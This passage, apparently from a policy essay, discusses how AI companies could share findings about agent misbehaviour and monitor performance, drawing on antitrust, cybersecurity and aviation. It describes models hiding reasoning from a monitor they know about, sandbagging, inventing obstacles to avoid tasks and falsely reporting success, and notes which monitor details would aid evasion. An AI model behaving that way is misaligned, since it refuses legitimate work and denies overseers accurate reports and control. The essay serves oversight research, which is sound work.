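Much of the benefit doesn't require transcripts, though. For the pooled bound, each company needs to report only how many sessions its monitor read, how many bad ones it found, and its estimated recall. For a shared test, the organiser can send it to each company and get back the scores. A company can also rebuild an incident with invented people and files, as long as someone checks that the rebuilt version is about as hard for the monitor to detect as the original. When even a rebuilt case would help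 attackers, members of the Frontier Model Forum could share it through their private channel. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes a plan to use that channel for material too hazardous to publish.

Competition law generally forbids rivals to make agreements that weaken competition between them, so it restricts some kinds of cooperation more than others. Sharing a list of ways in which agents misbehave is unlikely to weaken competition, but a joint promise to delay new models until monitoring improves would directly affect what customers can buy. Pachocki's proposal could run into this problem if companies carried it out by private agreement. The Frontier Model Forum had its members' lawyers help define what they may share, which suggests that the companies took legal risk seriously. Governments can also reduce that risk. In 2015 the US Congress exempted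 companies that exchange information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and it could do something similar for AI incidents.

### What future models might learn

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published description of a monitor may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to monitor. A reader of OpenAI's March description raised this worry about the share of traffic that OpenAI said it monitored. An OpenAI researcher replied that other developers seemed to be doing worse, and that making monitoring an industry norm mattered more.

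Later evidence makes the worry more concrete. In one of OpenAI's staged tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less to a monitor when the model's instructions mentioned the monitor, although nobody had told it to hide anything. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the same kind of information made no clear difference. Information the model had read only once during training might affect it less than information in its instructions.

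Keeping all monitoring secret would be a poor answer, because outsiders couldn't check whether it works, and a capable model might assume it is being monitored anyway. Companies can publish that a monitor exists and how often it succeeds, which would give a model little help in evading it. They can keep private the details that would help far more, such as the systems it doesn't cover, its exact threshold, and the cases it reliably misses. OpenAI can also filter such details from its own training data, but it can't make other developers do the same.

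### Everyone using the same detector

Suppose three companies each build their own detector, and each detector has a 10% chance of being unable to detect some new kind of misbehaviour. If these chances are independent and the misbehaviour occurs at all three companies, the chance that nobody notices is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the companies instead pool their research and all adopt the same improved detector, with only a 5% chance of being unable to detect it, each company is less likely to miss the misbehaviour. But the chance that nobody notices rises to one in 20, which is 50 times as high.

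The calculation overstates the benefit of separate detectors, because companies that read the same papers and train on similar text will already share some blind spots. It also assumes that a company that detects a problem tells the other two, which otherwise gain nothing from its different detector. Cooperation therefore helps most when companies share their findings and keep using different detection methods.

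Shared test sets carry a milder version of the same risk. Companies that tune their monitors on the same 100 cases will tend to become good at the same things. An outside body could hold back half the cases and use them only for checking. Taylor similarly recommends that a company leave the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training so that they remain an independent check.

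### Cybersecurity and aviation

Other industries have shared warnings for decades. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing and incident reporting. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange from which everyone learns, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. Companies that exchange the addresses of computers used in attacks are sharing information in this sense. Aviation has both formal accident investigations and voluntary channels, such as the NASA program that has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976.

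Threat sharing works in cybersecurity because the same attacker often goes after many targets. If one bank sees a malicious address, another can search its logs for that address within minutes. This approach also suits jailbreaks, and it suited the end of the Hugging Face investigation, when the same outside account turned up in both companies' records. An agent that invents an obstacle to avoid a task leaves no such identifier, so another company would have to search for a pattern of behaviour, which would produce false alarms.

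Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a fault that one airline discovers may be present in the others' fleets. The closest equivalent in AI is a single model that thousands of businesses use. A business that notices an agent falsely reporting success could warn the developer, who could then warn every other customer. Competing developers are more like rival aircraft manufacturers, which can learn from each other's faults but can't assume that their own products share them.

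The two industries also tend to find out about their failures. A crash is impossible to overlook, and investigators can work backwards from it to see which warnings people missed. Banks often discover theft too, although it may take months. If a model quietly does worse safety research, the company may never learn that its monitor failed. AI companies therefore particularly need reports of near misses and oddities that did no damage.

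*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. It compares features including whether a regulator runs the system, whether reporters can stay anonymous, how the system treats near misses, and what happens after a report. These features are worth studying because an engineer may be more willing to report a colleague's mistake to a body that can't fine the company. But the comparison is meant to guide design, and it doesn't establish how much sharing improved detection. That effect would be hard to isolate. Opening a reporting system raises the number of known incidents because people start reporting them, and better aircraft and training have also made aviation accidents rarer.

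AI companies could directly test whether sharing known kinds of misbehaviour improves detection. Suppose five companies list 40 kinds, each known to only one of them, and an outside body picks 20 at random to share with everyone. Three months later, the outside body tests each company's monitors on staged cases of every kind except those the company contributed. If recall has risen more for the shared kinds than for the others, sharing has helped. The companies would have to exclude anything too dangerous to hold back for three months, so the test would provide the least evidence about the most urgent cases.
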